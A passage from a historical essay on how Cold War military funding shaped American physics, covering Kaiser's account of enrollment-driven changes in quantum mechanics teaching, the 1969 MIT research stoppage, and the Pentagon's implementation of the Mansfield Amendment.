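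Martin also argues more broadly about who got to decide what "fundamental" meant. Philip Anderson, a theorist at Bell Laboratories, challenged particle physicists' narrow use of the word in his 1972 essay "More Is Different." He argued that large collections of atoms obey laws of their own, which are as fundamental as those of particles. Anderson wrote the essay partly because he thought solid-state physicists got too little recognition. Between Charles Kittel's election to the National Academy of Sciences in 1957 and Anderson's in 1967, the academy admitted six solid-state physicists and 27 nuclear and particle physicists.

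Physicists themselves fought over the standard historians might use to judge whether physics lost its way, and funding was one of the things at stake. Martin is sympathetic to Bromberg and Wilson, who think military and fundamental work helped each other, but he doesn't take a side on whether Forman was right.

Martin does think that particle physics, the more prestigious field, owed a good deal to solid-state physics, the more useful one. The publisher's summary of his 2018 book, *Solid State Insurrection* (University of Pittsburgh Press), describes solid-state physics as essential to the money and influence that American physics enjoyed. The field contributed to the transistor and magnetic resonance imaging, which gave the public and Congress reasons to believe that physics had practical benefits. Yet *Prestige Asymmetry in American Physics* (Martin, 2018) found that news reports on solid-state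 physics focused on technology, while those on particle physics focused on intellectual achievement.

If he is right, military and industrial demand for devices indirectly helped pay for the search for new particles. That would be an odd distortion, because applied work would have protected the least applied research. The claim is hard to prove, however. In the fight over the Stanford accelerator, officials argued about Soviet competition and national prestige and hardly mentioned the transistor. Solid-state physics may have improved the general reputation of physics without deciding any particular budget.

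### Both coexistence and redirection

The evidence supports both coexistence and redirection. Scully's career and the magnet laboratory's first years show that physicists could take military money and still do fundamental work. Nonlinear optics is the best case for redirection, because a weapons problem made some questions about light more attractive than others. The physicists who took up those questions learned new things about nature, so Forman's contrast between fundamental physics and military technique does not describe their work very well. The case does support his weaker claim that the military affected which parts of nature they studied.

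The size of the effect across American physics remains unknown. Bromberg, Wilson and Martin all chose their cases because something interesting had happened in them. To estimate the average effect, a historian would have to follow a random sample of physicists, perhaps from the doctoral classes of the 1950s. The many who left no papers to an archive would be the hardest to trace, and they may have had the least freedom to choose what they worked on.

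## Did training so many physicists change how physics was taught?

David Kaiser thinks that military demand changed American physics largely by making its classes larger. He criticizes Forman for "dollar determinism", meaning treating a change of funder as enough to explain a change of ideas. In Kaiser's account, the government wanted many more physicists than the country had and helped to pay for their training, so classes grew. A professor with a hundred students can set and grade calculations, but he can't easily discuss with each of them what quantum mechanics means. Students therefore learned to calculate and heard much less about the theory's puzzles. This could happen even if nobody at the Pentagon cared how physicists taught and no physicist deceived himself.

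This argument holds only if military demand filled the classes, which might have grown after the war anyway. The teaching must also have changed because the classes were large, rather than because of the habits physicists brought home from wartime laboratories or what employers wanted.

### Physicists as a stockpile

Soon after the war, officials and leading physicists began to talk about "scientific manpower", by which they meant trained scientists as a resource that the country should stockpile like rubber or tin. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist and AEC commissioner, described scientists as "tools of war" in *Scientific Manpower*, a speech he gave in December 1950, twelve days after President Truman declared a national emergency.

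Smyth assumed twenty years of tension in which war could start at any time. The AEC and its contractors already employed as many physicists as the whole country had in 1920, and he wanted more. He suggested taking physicists from the television industry and chemists from cosmetics. He also proposed a civilian Scientific Service Corps, whose board could move young scientists between projects or in and out of the armed forces. In practice, the government used draft deferments to keep science students in class until the late 1960s.

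But Smyth did not want anyone to direct basic research. He thought nobody could foresee its uses, and he warned that central control would deprive the country of much of the strength it was trying to preserve. His view fits the AEC's practice of funding accelerators partly to keep physicists in reserve. Kaiser reports that in 1953 three-quarters of the physicists who had finished doctorates with AEC support took jobs with the commission.

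Nearly all of these new physicists were men. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%. Because the total number of doctorates more than tripled, the number of women earning them each year may still have risen, from about six to ten. In 1953, one advertisement for a physics teaching job invited only white male citizens to apply.

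### The boom and the crash

According to Kaiser, the number of new physics doctorates per year doubled about every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, and every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The second figure overstates the change because it starts from a wartime low. Hecht gives about 150 doctorates a year just before the war and 500 in 1951. At Kaiser's postwar rate, 500 in 1951 implies only a little over 40 in 1945. Measured from 1940, the number doubled about every six years. That is still twice the old pace, but part of the boom was universities catching up after the war.

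The annual number of physics doctorates then stayed near 500 for almost a decade (Harmon 1962, *Physics PhD's…whence…whither…when?*). Hecht connects this plateau with President Eisenhower's cuts to military research in 1953. But the plateau had already begun by then, and a doctorate takes about five years, so the cuts can't have started it. The number began to rise again around 1960 and reached about 1,600 in 1970.

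Then the jobs disappeared. The American Institute of Physics ran a placement service at physics meetings, and Kaiser found its records:

| Year | Students registered | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

These ratios are not unemployment rates, because many people found jobs without the service. Still, they mark a sharp reversal from the 1950s, when employers had consistently outnumbered applicants at the service. Federal cuts during the Vietnam War were a large part of the cause. By 1980 the number of new physics doctorates had fallen 47% from its peak, by Kaiser's figures, while the number in all fields together had fallen 8%. Hecht's rounder numbers, from 1,600 to about 1,000, give a fall of 37%. Physics fell furthest, but history also fell 39%, even though there had been little effort to build up a reserve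 of historians.

Using a database of dissertations, Kaiser counted 52 institutions that granted physics doctorates in 1950, 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. Hecht gives the same numbers, but he relies on Kaiser's work, so he doesn't confirm them independently. Physics Today's *Science doctorates for high energy physics* cites a survey from around 1960 that covered 112 physics departments, "including all institutions granting doctorates in physics". The survey may also have covered departments that granted no doctorates, so 112 is an upper limit and is compatible with Kaiser's 78. His count could be somewhat low if some departments had doctoral programs but no graduates that year, or if some universities didn't send their dissertations to the database. In a 2020 lecture, Kaiser says the number doubled between 1958 and 1960, but this must be a slip, since by his own count it nearly doubled between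 1960 and 1970.

### Was the demand military?

Almost every field grew after the war, partly because the GI Bill helped more than two million veterans go to college. Physics grew fastest, but between 1945 and 1951 it outpaced engineering and psychology by only 12%. Psychology had much less to do with weapons, so general expansion probably explains a good deal of the early growth in physics. But defense research money supported nearly all physics graduate students in these years, and many might not have stayed for a doctorate without it.

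Other countries provide a better test. Britain and Canada had both taken part in the Manhattan Project, and physics there also grew unusually fast just after the war. In the decade after Sputnik, however, physics doctorates in Britain grew only as fast as doctorates in general, and in Canada they grew almost 20% more slowly. Only the Soviet Union resembled the United States. The number of new physicists entering the Soviet labor force grew by an average of 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times the rate for all scientists.

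The countries where physics kept outgrowing other fields were the United States and the Soviet Union, the two main rivals in the arms race. This is good evidence that the Cold War increased the demand for physicists. A nuclear weapons program alone doesn't explain the difference, because Britain had one too. The Americans were also worried about how many scientists the Soviet Union was training.

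That worry rested on a bad comparison. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT studied Soviet technical education at research centers that the CIA secretly funded. Readers of their reports came away with the claim that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. By DeWitt's figures, there were four American graduates in all subjects for every three Soviet ones. But about three-quarters of the Soviet graduates were in science and technology, against a quarter of the Americans. The Soviet lead was therefore

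(3 × 0.75) / (4 × 0.25) = 2.25

The Soviet total included correspondence students, who mailed their homework to overworked instructors and never saw a laboratory. The United States had three times as many full-time students as the Soviet Union. If the shares studying science and technology were the same among full-time students as among all students, 75% in the Soviet Union and 25% in the United States, the Soviet lead disappears, since (1 × 0.75) / (3 × 0.25) = 1.

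The categories were also misleading. "Engineering and applied sciences" in DeWitt's tables included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry and mathematics. In physics, the United States was graduating twice as many people as the Soviet Union. DeWitt and Korol had both warned readers about such comparisons, and Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side.

Officials, journalists and physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. Hans Bethe used it in radio talks after Sputnik, although he asked in penciled notes on the typescript where it came from. Isidor Rabi urged Eisenhower to use the satellite as a reason to train more scientists. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion. In its first four years the act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, at a time when American universities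 awarded about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

This episode supports Kevles's view that physicists used the state's fears for their own purposes. It also shows a limit of Forman's method. Congress justified the fellowships on national security grounds but provided them through an education law, so a historian who counted only defense patronage would miss them.

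However, Sputnik came too late to explain the change in teaching that Kaiser describes, most of which had happened by the mid-1950s. That change came during the first boom, in which returning veterans and the general growth of universities played a larger part.

### From paradoxes to standard problems

In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) studies the effect on teaching through one subject, quantum mechanics for first-year graduate students. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of different results, and physicists still disagree about what happens when a measurement produces one of them. A professor can spend weeks on this problem or skip it and teach students to calculate the energy levels of hydrogen.

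Before the war, American professors usually discussed how to interpret quantum mechanics when they taught it. Such questions took up nearly a fifth of the 1939 lecture notes from Robert Oppenheimer's course at Berkeley. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely anyone can know a particle's position and momentum at the same time. Oppenheimer went through clever attempts to get around it and showed why each one failed before his students did their first practical calculation.

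From 1929 to 1969, graduate students at Caltech kept shared notebooks of the questions they got in their oral exams. In the 1930s examiners asked how observation differs in quantum and classical mechanics, and about the physical meaning of the wave function, the mathematical object physicists use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. In 1953 a student who had prepared from the old entries complained that "analysis of paradoxes and queer logical points was of no use in the exam". Other students advised memorizing the standard calculations. The notebooks are unusually good evidence, because the students wrote them to help each other pass and had little reason to misreport the questions.

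Written exams changed in the same way. Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Columbia and MIT often set essay questions on interpretation as late as the 1940s, but by the mid-1950s they had replaced these with standard calculations.

### Large and small classes in the 1950s

Many things changed between the 1930s and the 1950s, so Kaiser also compared departments within the 1950s. He collected their lecture notes and measured how much of each course dealt with interpretation. Where enrollment records had not survived, he estimated the class size from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. His estimates were right for the courses he could check.

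The more practical courses had about three times as many students as the more philosophical ones and spent about a fifth as much time on conceptual questions. The practical classes averaged 39.3 students, compared with 12.7 in the philosophical ones. Interpretation took up 2.6% of the material in the practical courses and 12.8% in the philosophical ones, or about one lecture in a course of forty compared with five.

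Lothar Nordheim, who taught one of the small classes, raised philosophical questions in his lectures even though few physicists had closer ties to the military. He had worked at the Oak Ridge laboratory during the war and then directed its physics division. In the spring of 1950 he taught quantum mechanics to a dozen students at Duke University, and by that autumn he was working full-time on the hydrogen bomb. In his first lecture at Duke, he asked what quantum mechanics does to causality, and one student wrote down the answer as an obscenity. He spent two more lectures on the double-slit experiment, which Scully later adapted for his quantum eraser.

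At Cornell, Freeman Dyson taught a class nearly three times as large and told them he wouldn't follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy". At Chicago, Enrico Fermi spent twice as long on a family of mathematical functions used for the hydrogen atom as on the uncertainty principle. Hans Bethe dealt with attempts to evade that principle in a single remark.

Nordheim's course is strong evidence that weapons work did not by itself make a physicist teach in a practical way. He had learned quantum mechanics in Europe in the 1920s, which might explain his interest in its puzzles, but so had Bethe and Fermi. Kaiser also checked whether employers were responsible for how physics was taught, since by 1953 industry was hiring more new physics PhDs than universities were. He found no correlation between a department's teaching style and the jobs its students took.

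However, Kaiser cites notes from only about ten courses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of enrollment from differences between departments. Besides Nordheim, the philosophical teachers he names were at Nebraska and Minnesota, while the large practical classes were at places like Cornell and Chicago. Professors in those famous departments may have wanted students who could join a research project quickly, whatever the class size.

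A more general objection is that any theory becomes routine with age. Few professors of Newtonian mechanics in 1950 would have spent much time on what a force really is. In the early 1940s many American physicists with doctorates had never taken a course in quantum mechanics, but by the early 1960s Richard Feynman was teaching it to Caltech freshmen. A physicist argued in Physics Today in March 1969 that the fashion for teaching advanced material so early gave students mathematical technique without physical insight. But the theory's age can't explain why the courses at Duke and Cornell were so different, because it was the same at both.

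### The Schiff and Bohm textbooks

Two students from Oppenheimer's circle at Berkeley wrote the first important American textbooks on quantum mechanics after the war. Leonard Schiff, a former postdoctoral fellow there, published *Quantum Mechanics* in 1949, and David Bohm, who had earned his doctorate there, published *Quantum Theory* in 1951. Most practical calculations begin with the Schrödinger equation, which appears on page 21 of Schiff's book and page 191 of Bohm's. Bohm used the earlier pages for the kind of conceptual puzzle that Oppenheimer had discussed in class.

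Schiff's and Bohm's textbooks both got very good reviews. One reviewer found that Schiff covered more applications in two-thirds the length, while Bohm explained the physics more clearly. But Schiff's book became the standard and had new editions in 1955 and 1968. Bohm's did not, and he failed to find a publisher for a second textbook.

Kaiser thinks Schiff's book succeeded because it suited large classes. Its homework problems were famously good, which matters to a professor with sixty students. A Berkeley physicist whom the publisher consulted about a third edition wrote sixteen pages on why the book had succeeded, and began by calling it very practical. Edward Gerjuoy, who had also studied with Oppenheimer, regretted that Schiff hurried past the philosophical questions but understood why. He wrote that a baffled student hardly knows what to write down on those subjects, and that the professor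 usually avoids asking about them in the exam.

Politics is the obvious rival explanation for why Bohm's textbook did less well than Schiff's. Bohm had refused to name names to the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was investigating alleged communists in the Manhattan Project. Princeton forced him out within months of the book's publication. He left for Brazil, where he had to give up his American passport, and later moved to Israel, then London. Schiff came to head his department at Stanford and edit the influential series that included his book. A textbook does better when its author can revise it, teach from it and recommend it to colleagues, and Bohm could do little of this in the United States.

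The fate of these two books therefore can't show that class size was decisive. If exile did hurt Bohm's book, the Cold War affected teaching through political persecution as well as enrollment. Kaiser also overstates the book's disappearance. He writes that nobody reissued it in Bohm's lifetime, but one of his notes lists a Dover reprint from 1989, three years before Bohm died.

Class size also can't easily explain why Schiff wrote a more practical book than Bohm. Schiff's department at Stanford was small, admitting only ten to twelve new graduate students in physics a year in the early 1950s, soon after his book came out. Bohm tried out his material on classes of about twenty at Princeton. Enrollment better explains why other professors adopted Schiff's book.

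### Homework in 33 textbooks

Kaiser and his assistants found 33 textbooks for first-year graduate students that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979. They copied all 6,261 homework problems and sorted them by whether the student had to calculate something or explain it in words. About 10% required an explanation in words. In his lecture, Kaiser says the share was 10% during the boom and rose to almost 50% in books published soon after the crash.

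Textbook reviewers' tastes also changed. In the 1930s they argued with authors' philosophical views but assumed a textbook should include some philosophy, whereas in the 1950s and 1960s they praised authors for leaving it out. Some older physicists objected. George Uhlenbeck complained in 1963 that his colleagues taught the mathematical techniques because they were easy to teach, even though students most needed to understand the concepts.

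Foreign textbooks support Kaiser's explanation. British and Soviet physics classes also grew quickly after the war, and textbooks there contained few discussion problems until enrollments fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no comparable surge, and their physicists kept writing long chapters on interpretation. American reviewers found some of this philosophy "excessive". National traditions may account for part of the difference, but American textbooks had also been philosophical before the war.

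British physics classes grew mostly because British universities were growing, yet the textbooks changed in much the same way as the American ones. This suggests that large classes changed the teaching whether or not military demand caused the growth. A civilian agency that expanded American physics as quickly would probably have changed the teaching too. Forman could answer that no civilian agency was offering to, and that the change in American classrooms was still a result of the Cold War.

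### After 1970

Discussion returned to physics teaching when enrollments collapsed. Stanford's department took in 37 new graduate students in 1969, but only 18 in 1970 and 16 in 1972. In September 1972 it set a new comprehensive exam in which 40% of the problems required short answers or essays, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. It also started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics" that year.

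Kaiser says in his lecture that Stanford had used a true-false exam for almost twenty years. In his book he says only that the faculty "flirted" with the idea, which is more believable because, by his own figures, about a fifth of the problems in the 1960s still required written answers. Stanford reduced discussion during the boom but did not eliminate it.

New textbooks also included discussion questions. Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick put long lists of them in their 1974 textbook, which they drafted as enrollments were falling. For one question, students had to find the mistake in the claim that a particle can't really tunnel through a barrier because nobody can detect it on the way. Nordheim had discussed a very similar problem at Duke. In a 1976 textbook by three physicists at Rice University, more than half the problems were discussion questions.

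The return of discussion problems is some of Kaiser's best evidence, because the teaching changed back when the classes shrank. But around 1970 many students also became suspicious of technical training that served the military, and they might have asked for more discussion even in large classes. The British and Soviet textbooks make it less likely that student attitudes fully explain the change, since discussion problems returned there too when enrollments fell.

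Kaiser denies that the practical teaching of the boom years was "dumbing down". The later editions of Schiff's textbook included problems for beginning graduate students that leading physicists could not have solved ten or twenty years earlier. Students became extremely good at calculating, which they needed for research on nuclei, solids and lasers, but this left them less time to study what the equations mean. Whether that was a bad exchange depends on what physicists should be trained to do, and Schiff and Bohm would have disagreed about that.

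### From the classroom to research

Large enrollments also affected which research a department valued. In the early 1950s Berkeley had more than two hundred graduate students in physics, and each needed a thesis topic. The department let go of Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory. The chairman thought Good's teaching and output were satisfactory and admitted the research might prove important, but it was "not the sort of work that can readily be used for Ph.D. theses". The department had recently given another young physicist an early promotion, largely because he was good at inventing problems for students.

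As far as the letters show, no military sponsor took part in this decision. But the decision made work on foundations riskier for a young physicist than work he could divide into many small projects. Forman was looking for this kind of influence, and Kaiser can document it without guessing at anyone's private beliefs. However, this is only one case, and Berkeley was the largest department in the country.

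Growth also made it harder to know physics as a whole. In 1928 Berkeley expected doctoral students to have "a good general knowledge of the entire field of physics", but after the war few departments still asked for this. The *Physical Review* published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. For years the American Physical Society refused to split the journal because its leaders didn't want physicists to separate into specialties. But in 1965, when subscribers could choose to receive only half of it, just 45% kept both halves. In 1970 it became four journals. The drawback of what Kevles calls diversification was that physicists in different branches read less and less of each other's work.

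Kaiser argues that interest in the foundations of quantum mechanics revived after the crash, a revival he had described in an earlier book, *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011). But some of the physicists whom Freire calls quantum dissenters took up experimental tests of Bell's theorem in the late 1960s, before enrollments collapsed, so the drop in enrollments can't have started the revival. Smaller classes may have helped it spread, because professors had more time for such questions and no longer needed a supply of easy thesis topics. The collapse of the job market may also have helped, because young physicists with little chance of a normal career risked less by working on an unfashionable problem.

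## How did scientists and Congress turn against defense funding in the Vietnam years?

In 1969, as jobs for new physicists were disappearing, defense funding of university science came under attack on campus and in Washington. Many students and some professors thought the money made universities complicit in the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research instead. Physicists with defense contracts had trouble satisfying both groups of critics. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, published in Physics Today in February 1970, noted that a physicist who had called his work pure for years might have to defend it to militant students after telling the Pentagon it was militarily relevant.

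### The March 4 stoppage at MIT

The campus revolt best known among physicists began with a dinner conversation among physics graduate students at MIT, according to *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011). The students called on researchers to stop work on March 4, 1969, and recruited professors such as Victor Weisskopf, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The students and professors soon fell out. The students stayed in the Science Action Coordinating Committee, which wanted MIT to give up all Defense Department research money, while the professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. MIT's administration canceled classes for a day of discussion, which made the stoppage less like a strike.

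On March 4, audiences often filled a 1,200-seat auditorium, but most MIT laboratories worked much as usual. The physics department supplied more signatures than any other department for a protest letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser. Engineers were less interested. Researchers at the Argonne laboratory in Illinois announced a 16-hour "work-in" in response to the protest. March 4 is good evidence that academic physicists were discontented, but not that everyone who depended on defense money was in revolt.

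Ronald Probstein of MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory gave one of the day's most useful talks. In 1966 the laboratory had $300,000 in defense contracts, all for research relevant to missile re-entry and space exploration. After months of meetings, its staff decided this was unbalanced and looked for other problems to study, including smog, desalination and the spread of bladder infections. By 1969 the laboratory's outside contracts had doubled, and only 35% of the money came from defense. If the $300,000 was all its outside money in 1966, defense funding fell to about $210,000, while civilian sponsors added nearly $400,000.

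Probstein's experience supports part of the distortion thesis. The same knowledge of fluids applied to both missiles and smokestacks, so the sponsor strongly influenced which the staff studied. Probstein said that professors, once settled in a line of research, rarely use the freedom their training gives them. But his colleagues noticed the pattern and changed it voluntarily, although civilian agencies rejected many of their proposals.

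### The argument over the weapons laboratories

The protesters' main targets were two large laboratories that MIT ran for the government. Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and missile defense, got 98% of its money from the Defense Department. The Instrumentation Laboratory got more than half of its budget from the department. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, specialized in inertial guidance, which calculates a vehicle's position from measurements of its own motion. The laboratory designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

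In April 1969 MIT appointed a panel to review both laboratories. Panel member Weisskopf worried that defense research crowded out other work. Chomsky, also on the panel, pointed out that everyone at the Instrumentation Laboratory needed a security clearance. In his view, people had to accept the government's national-security policy before they could work there, so the laboratory's claims of independence meant little.

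Paul Easton, a physicist who had recently left Lincoln, told the panel that working there "does something to your head". He had analyzed missile tests for an antimissile system that he and most of his group didn't expect to work. They kept going, he said, out of loyalty to each other, which gradually extended up to the secretary of defense. Forman described a similar change of outlook, but Easton's colleagues had few illusions about the value of their research, since they joked about the politicians who believed in it.

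The laboratories' defenders replied that military sponsors left them more freedom than industry would. Roger Woodbury, Draper's deputy, said companies tied engineers to the techniques they had patented, whereas his laboratory could build an impractical device just to prove a principle. Under questioning, he conceded the laboratory had no money for unrestricted research. Lincoln's staff argued that their independence let them give the Pentagon unwelcome advice. They had reviewed the planned Sentinel antimissile system and found it would not be effective.

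William McMillan, who had been science adviser to the American commander in Vietnam, had made nearly the opposite complaint on March 4. He thought academic scientists were contributing little or nothing to the war, and he listed problems they could have been solving, such as finding mines. His complaint suggests that two decades of defense contracts had not made professors responsive to the armed services' immediate needs. It doesn't refute Forman, because the military also paid for research with more distant uses.

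### The separations and the protests against JASON

Columbia gave up its Electronics Research Laboratory, a different laboratory from the one where Townes built the maser, in 1967. Hecht gives the dates of the main separations:

| University | Laboratory | Year | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Electronics Research Laboratory | 1967 | Riverside Research Institute |
| Stanford | Stanford Research Institute | 1970 | SRI International |
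| MIT | Instrumentation Laboratory | 1972 | Charles Stark Draper Laboratory |
| Michigan | Willow Run Laboratories | 1972 | |

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, but Michigan separated from its Willow Run laboratory. Hecht thinks that separation mattered most for optics, because laser holography, which records three-dimensional images, began at Willow Run.

The protesters had hoped to convert such laboratories to civilian work, but they mostly failed. Bridger concludes that the separations helped defense research grow at less prestigious universities and at private firms in the suburbs. Counting only research on elite campuses would therefore make American science's move away from military work look larger than it was.

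Protesters also targeted individual consultants, especially after 1971, when the leaked Pentagon Papers described the part that JASON, a summer advisory group, had played in the war. Its members had helped plan an "electronic barrier" of sensors and mines against North Vietnamese infiltration. Several said they had hoped it would help wind down the war. For four days in April 1972, protesters occupied Columbia's physics building, where five members worked. Activists from Berkeley interviewed other members, including Townes, and objected that JASON advised the military on how to reach its goals but never questioned them.

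Donald Glaser, one of the members interviewed, said that the military planners "used us technically but didn't listen to us". His remark strongly supports Forman's claim that physicists were used, though it concerns their advice and not their research.

### Mansfield's case for civilian money

According to The Harvard Crimson's *March 4*, the MIT students also proposed that civilian agencies distribute all federal money for pure science, leaving the Defense Department with projects that had a "direct relation to military necessity". Congress adopted a similarly worded rule that November, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. DuBridge apparently leaned against such a restriction, much as he had when the NSF was new.

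Hecht reports that Pentagon auditors had already found a disappointing return on basic research and wanted to concentrate on specific missions. In Project Hindsight, published in 1966, Pentagon researchers traced the recent discoveries and inventions that had improved weapons systems. They concluded that research funded and managed by the Defense Department or its contractors had produced useful results more efficiently than civilian research had. Officials could cite this finding to justify cutting research with no military purpose, but it was a poor argument for letting the NSF run the rest.

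Mansfield was concerned about how much universities depended on the military. Under the budget request for fiscal 1970, he said, the Defense Department would spend $311 million on academic basic research and the NSF $277 million. He wanted to cut the Pentagon's spending to a quarter of the NSF's by mid-1971. If the NSF's spending stayed the same, military support would fall by more than three-quarters, to about $69 million. He hoped other agencies would take over the projects, but added that a smaller total "would not be a national calamity".

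John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, disputed the figures because they included applied research, much of it secret. He also thought the NSF would make a poor intermediary, because military laboratories needed direct contact with researchers to learn of results early and adjust their plans. NSF officials could do this job, he argued, only if they attended the same military briefings. Foster defended the funding on the grounds that the military did influence research, as Forman argues, and that it should.

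Cornell physicist Jay Orear supported Mansfield in a letter to *Physics Today* titled "A vote for Mansfield." He thought very little military-sponsored university research was any more relevant to the military than research funded by the NSF, and he objected that professors were taking public money under a false description. He also warned that an agency short of money will cut its secondary missions first, as was happening to the magnet laboratory at MIT. The magazine's editor replied that if academics gave up defense research, they might lose the knowledge they needed to argue with Pentagon experts in public.

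Orear's letter shows that a physicist could oppose military funding without believing that it had changed the research.

### How the Pentagon applied Section 203

In Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on November 19, 1969, Congress barred the use of that year's defense money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People soon called this section the Mansfield Amendment.

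Foster's office at first said that no new kind of review was needed, since the Pentagon already supported only relevant research. Mansfield was furious. On December 2 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, ordered managers to state each project's military purpose in writing and to end any project that failed the test.

In June 1970 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported the result to Mansfield in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*. The Defense Department had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.5%. Only 220 of these involved money for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available. The services had already committed most of the $8.8 million or were spending it in their own laboratories, and they canceled just $2.2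 million in planned spending.

One year's budget understates the loss because the agencies paid for research in installments over many years. The Air Force alone disqualified 72 projects that had received nearly $19 million in earlier years and might otherwise have received more.

Physics lost far more than average. The Navy disqualified 47 of the 200 general physics projects that GAO reviewed and 29 of the 52 in nuclear physics. The Air Force rejected 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, which had cost about $12 million. In April 1970 the Navy decided to drop its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particles. It also ended support for a radio astronomy project on which ONR had spent $4.6 million over 15 years.

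Nobody had told the reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant. In Navy general physics, the scientific officers who knew the projects rejected only five, but their superiors raised the number to 47. In Air Force astronomy, a special committee rejected 88, but a more senior official restored 73 of them because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance. ARPA rejected nothing, not even a plan to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists, which it justified with examples such as planning an airdrop of safe-conduct passes.

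Budget cuts also affected these decisions. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, explained in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* that the questionable projects were worth far less than the amount he already had to cut. The Air Force therefore used Section 203 mainly to choose where to cut. Many physicists who blamed Mansfield for a lost contract might have lost it anyway, though perhaps to someone in a different field.

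### The softer test and the NSF

The House Armed Services Committee turned against the restriction within months, saying it would hurt research the country might need in five or ten years. The Senate wanted to keep it. They compromised on Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, enacted on October 7, 1970, which dropped the words "direct", "apparent" and "specific" and required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". The secretary of defense would decide whether a project had one. In Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, Mansfield called the new wording worse than no amendment at all, because it left the Pentagon to judge its own projects.

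In Section 205 Congress also said that basic science should get more federal support, with a larger share of it coming through the NSF. This was a statement of opinion and provided no money. The administration had already asked for a $73 million increase for the NSF in fiscal 1971, partly so the NSF could take over good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped.

The NSF only partly replaced the money that physicists lost from other agencies. Carl York of the White House science office said in November 1970 that four agencies supplied 99% of federal money for research in university physics departments. Between 1969 and 1970, support from three of them, the Defense Department, the AEC and NASA, fell by $51.3 million, while the NSF's support rose by $16.2 million, less than a third of the loss. Section 203 can't explain most of that loss, since it didn't apply to the AEC or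 NASA.

### Military research or military wording?

More than nine out of ten projects passed the strict test of 1969. A supporter of Forman could take this as proof that the research really was military, but it could equally mean that officials knew how to describe almost anything as military. They told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant. The Navy's review form had a category for projects that failed as written but would pass with a revised title or statement of objectives.

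A group at Stanford tried to find out which explanation was right. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers 1974) describes its study of all 111 of the university's defense contracts active on February 9, 1971. The group compared professors' descriptions of their research with those the military's contract monitors had written in the Pentagon's files, and the two often differed greatly. William Spicer was studying disordered semiconductors, and the Army's file connected his work with night-vision devices. He protested that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. The Army Research Office's chief scientist answered that basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder.

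Glantz and Albers think defense-funded research already had real military purposes before the amendment. In their account, the Pentagon received four to ten times as many proposals as it could fund and chose those that met its needs, so it could influence what professors studied without pressuring anyone. A project's military purpose could also lie in its equipment. The Navy supported a superconducting accelerator at Stanford because it hoped to use the same very-low-temperature refrigeration for radar on ships, regardless of what the physicists learned from the electron beam.

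This is close to Forman's argument and much better documented, but the sample has a serious flaw. By February 1971 the services had spent a year removing projects they couldn't justify, so a study of the remaining projects was bound to find mostly relevant ones. Glantz and Albers say that a proposal needed approval for both its science and its military relevance. Yet GAO's files show that, before these cuts, the Army Research Office's branch in Durham had supported one mathematician's work on Riemann surfaces for 16 years, although the Army laboratories it consulted saw no direct application. It had renewed another mathematics project eight times with no sign that anyone considered the Army's needs. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that the 1970 review was the first time top management had looked at the research in detail.

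The overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence for either side, but the pattern of failures is more informative. Officials often couldn't find a military use for their nuclear physics projects, even though they had a strong incentive to find one. This suggests that the armed services had for years paid for physics they had little reason to steer. Foster, by contrast, readily named sensors and electronic components among the fields the Pentagon needed. This difference fits the earlier evidence that military interests affected quantum electronics much more than particle physics.

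The review also describes how the Navy steered its research more closely. The chief of naval research told GAO that the Navy's nuclear physicists should work on controlled fusion on earth rather than on energy sources in the universe, and he chose which projects to keep on that basis.

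## What happened to university science when the military money was withdrawn?

The Pentagon's 1970 review disqualified few projects, but military support for universities soon fell by most of the amount Senator Mansfield had wanted to cut. Gross and colleagues report in *Retreating from Science* that the Defense Department's funding of university research dropped by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

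Historians can use this withdrawal to test the distortion thesis. If defense money had drawn physicists toward certain subjects, those subjects should have declined relative to others once the money was gone. If physicists had chosen their subjects freely, they should have kept to them as far as their smaller budgets allowed.

### What a withdrawal can reveal

The NSF replaced only part of the lost military money, so a physicist who lost a Navy contract usually had less money as well as a different sponsor. If he then gave up experiments for theory, he may have done so because he no longer had a laboratory, rather than because his interests had changed. If the NSF had taken over every defense contract at the same price, any change in research could have been attributed to the new sponsor.

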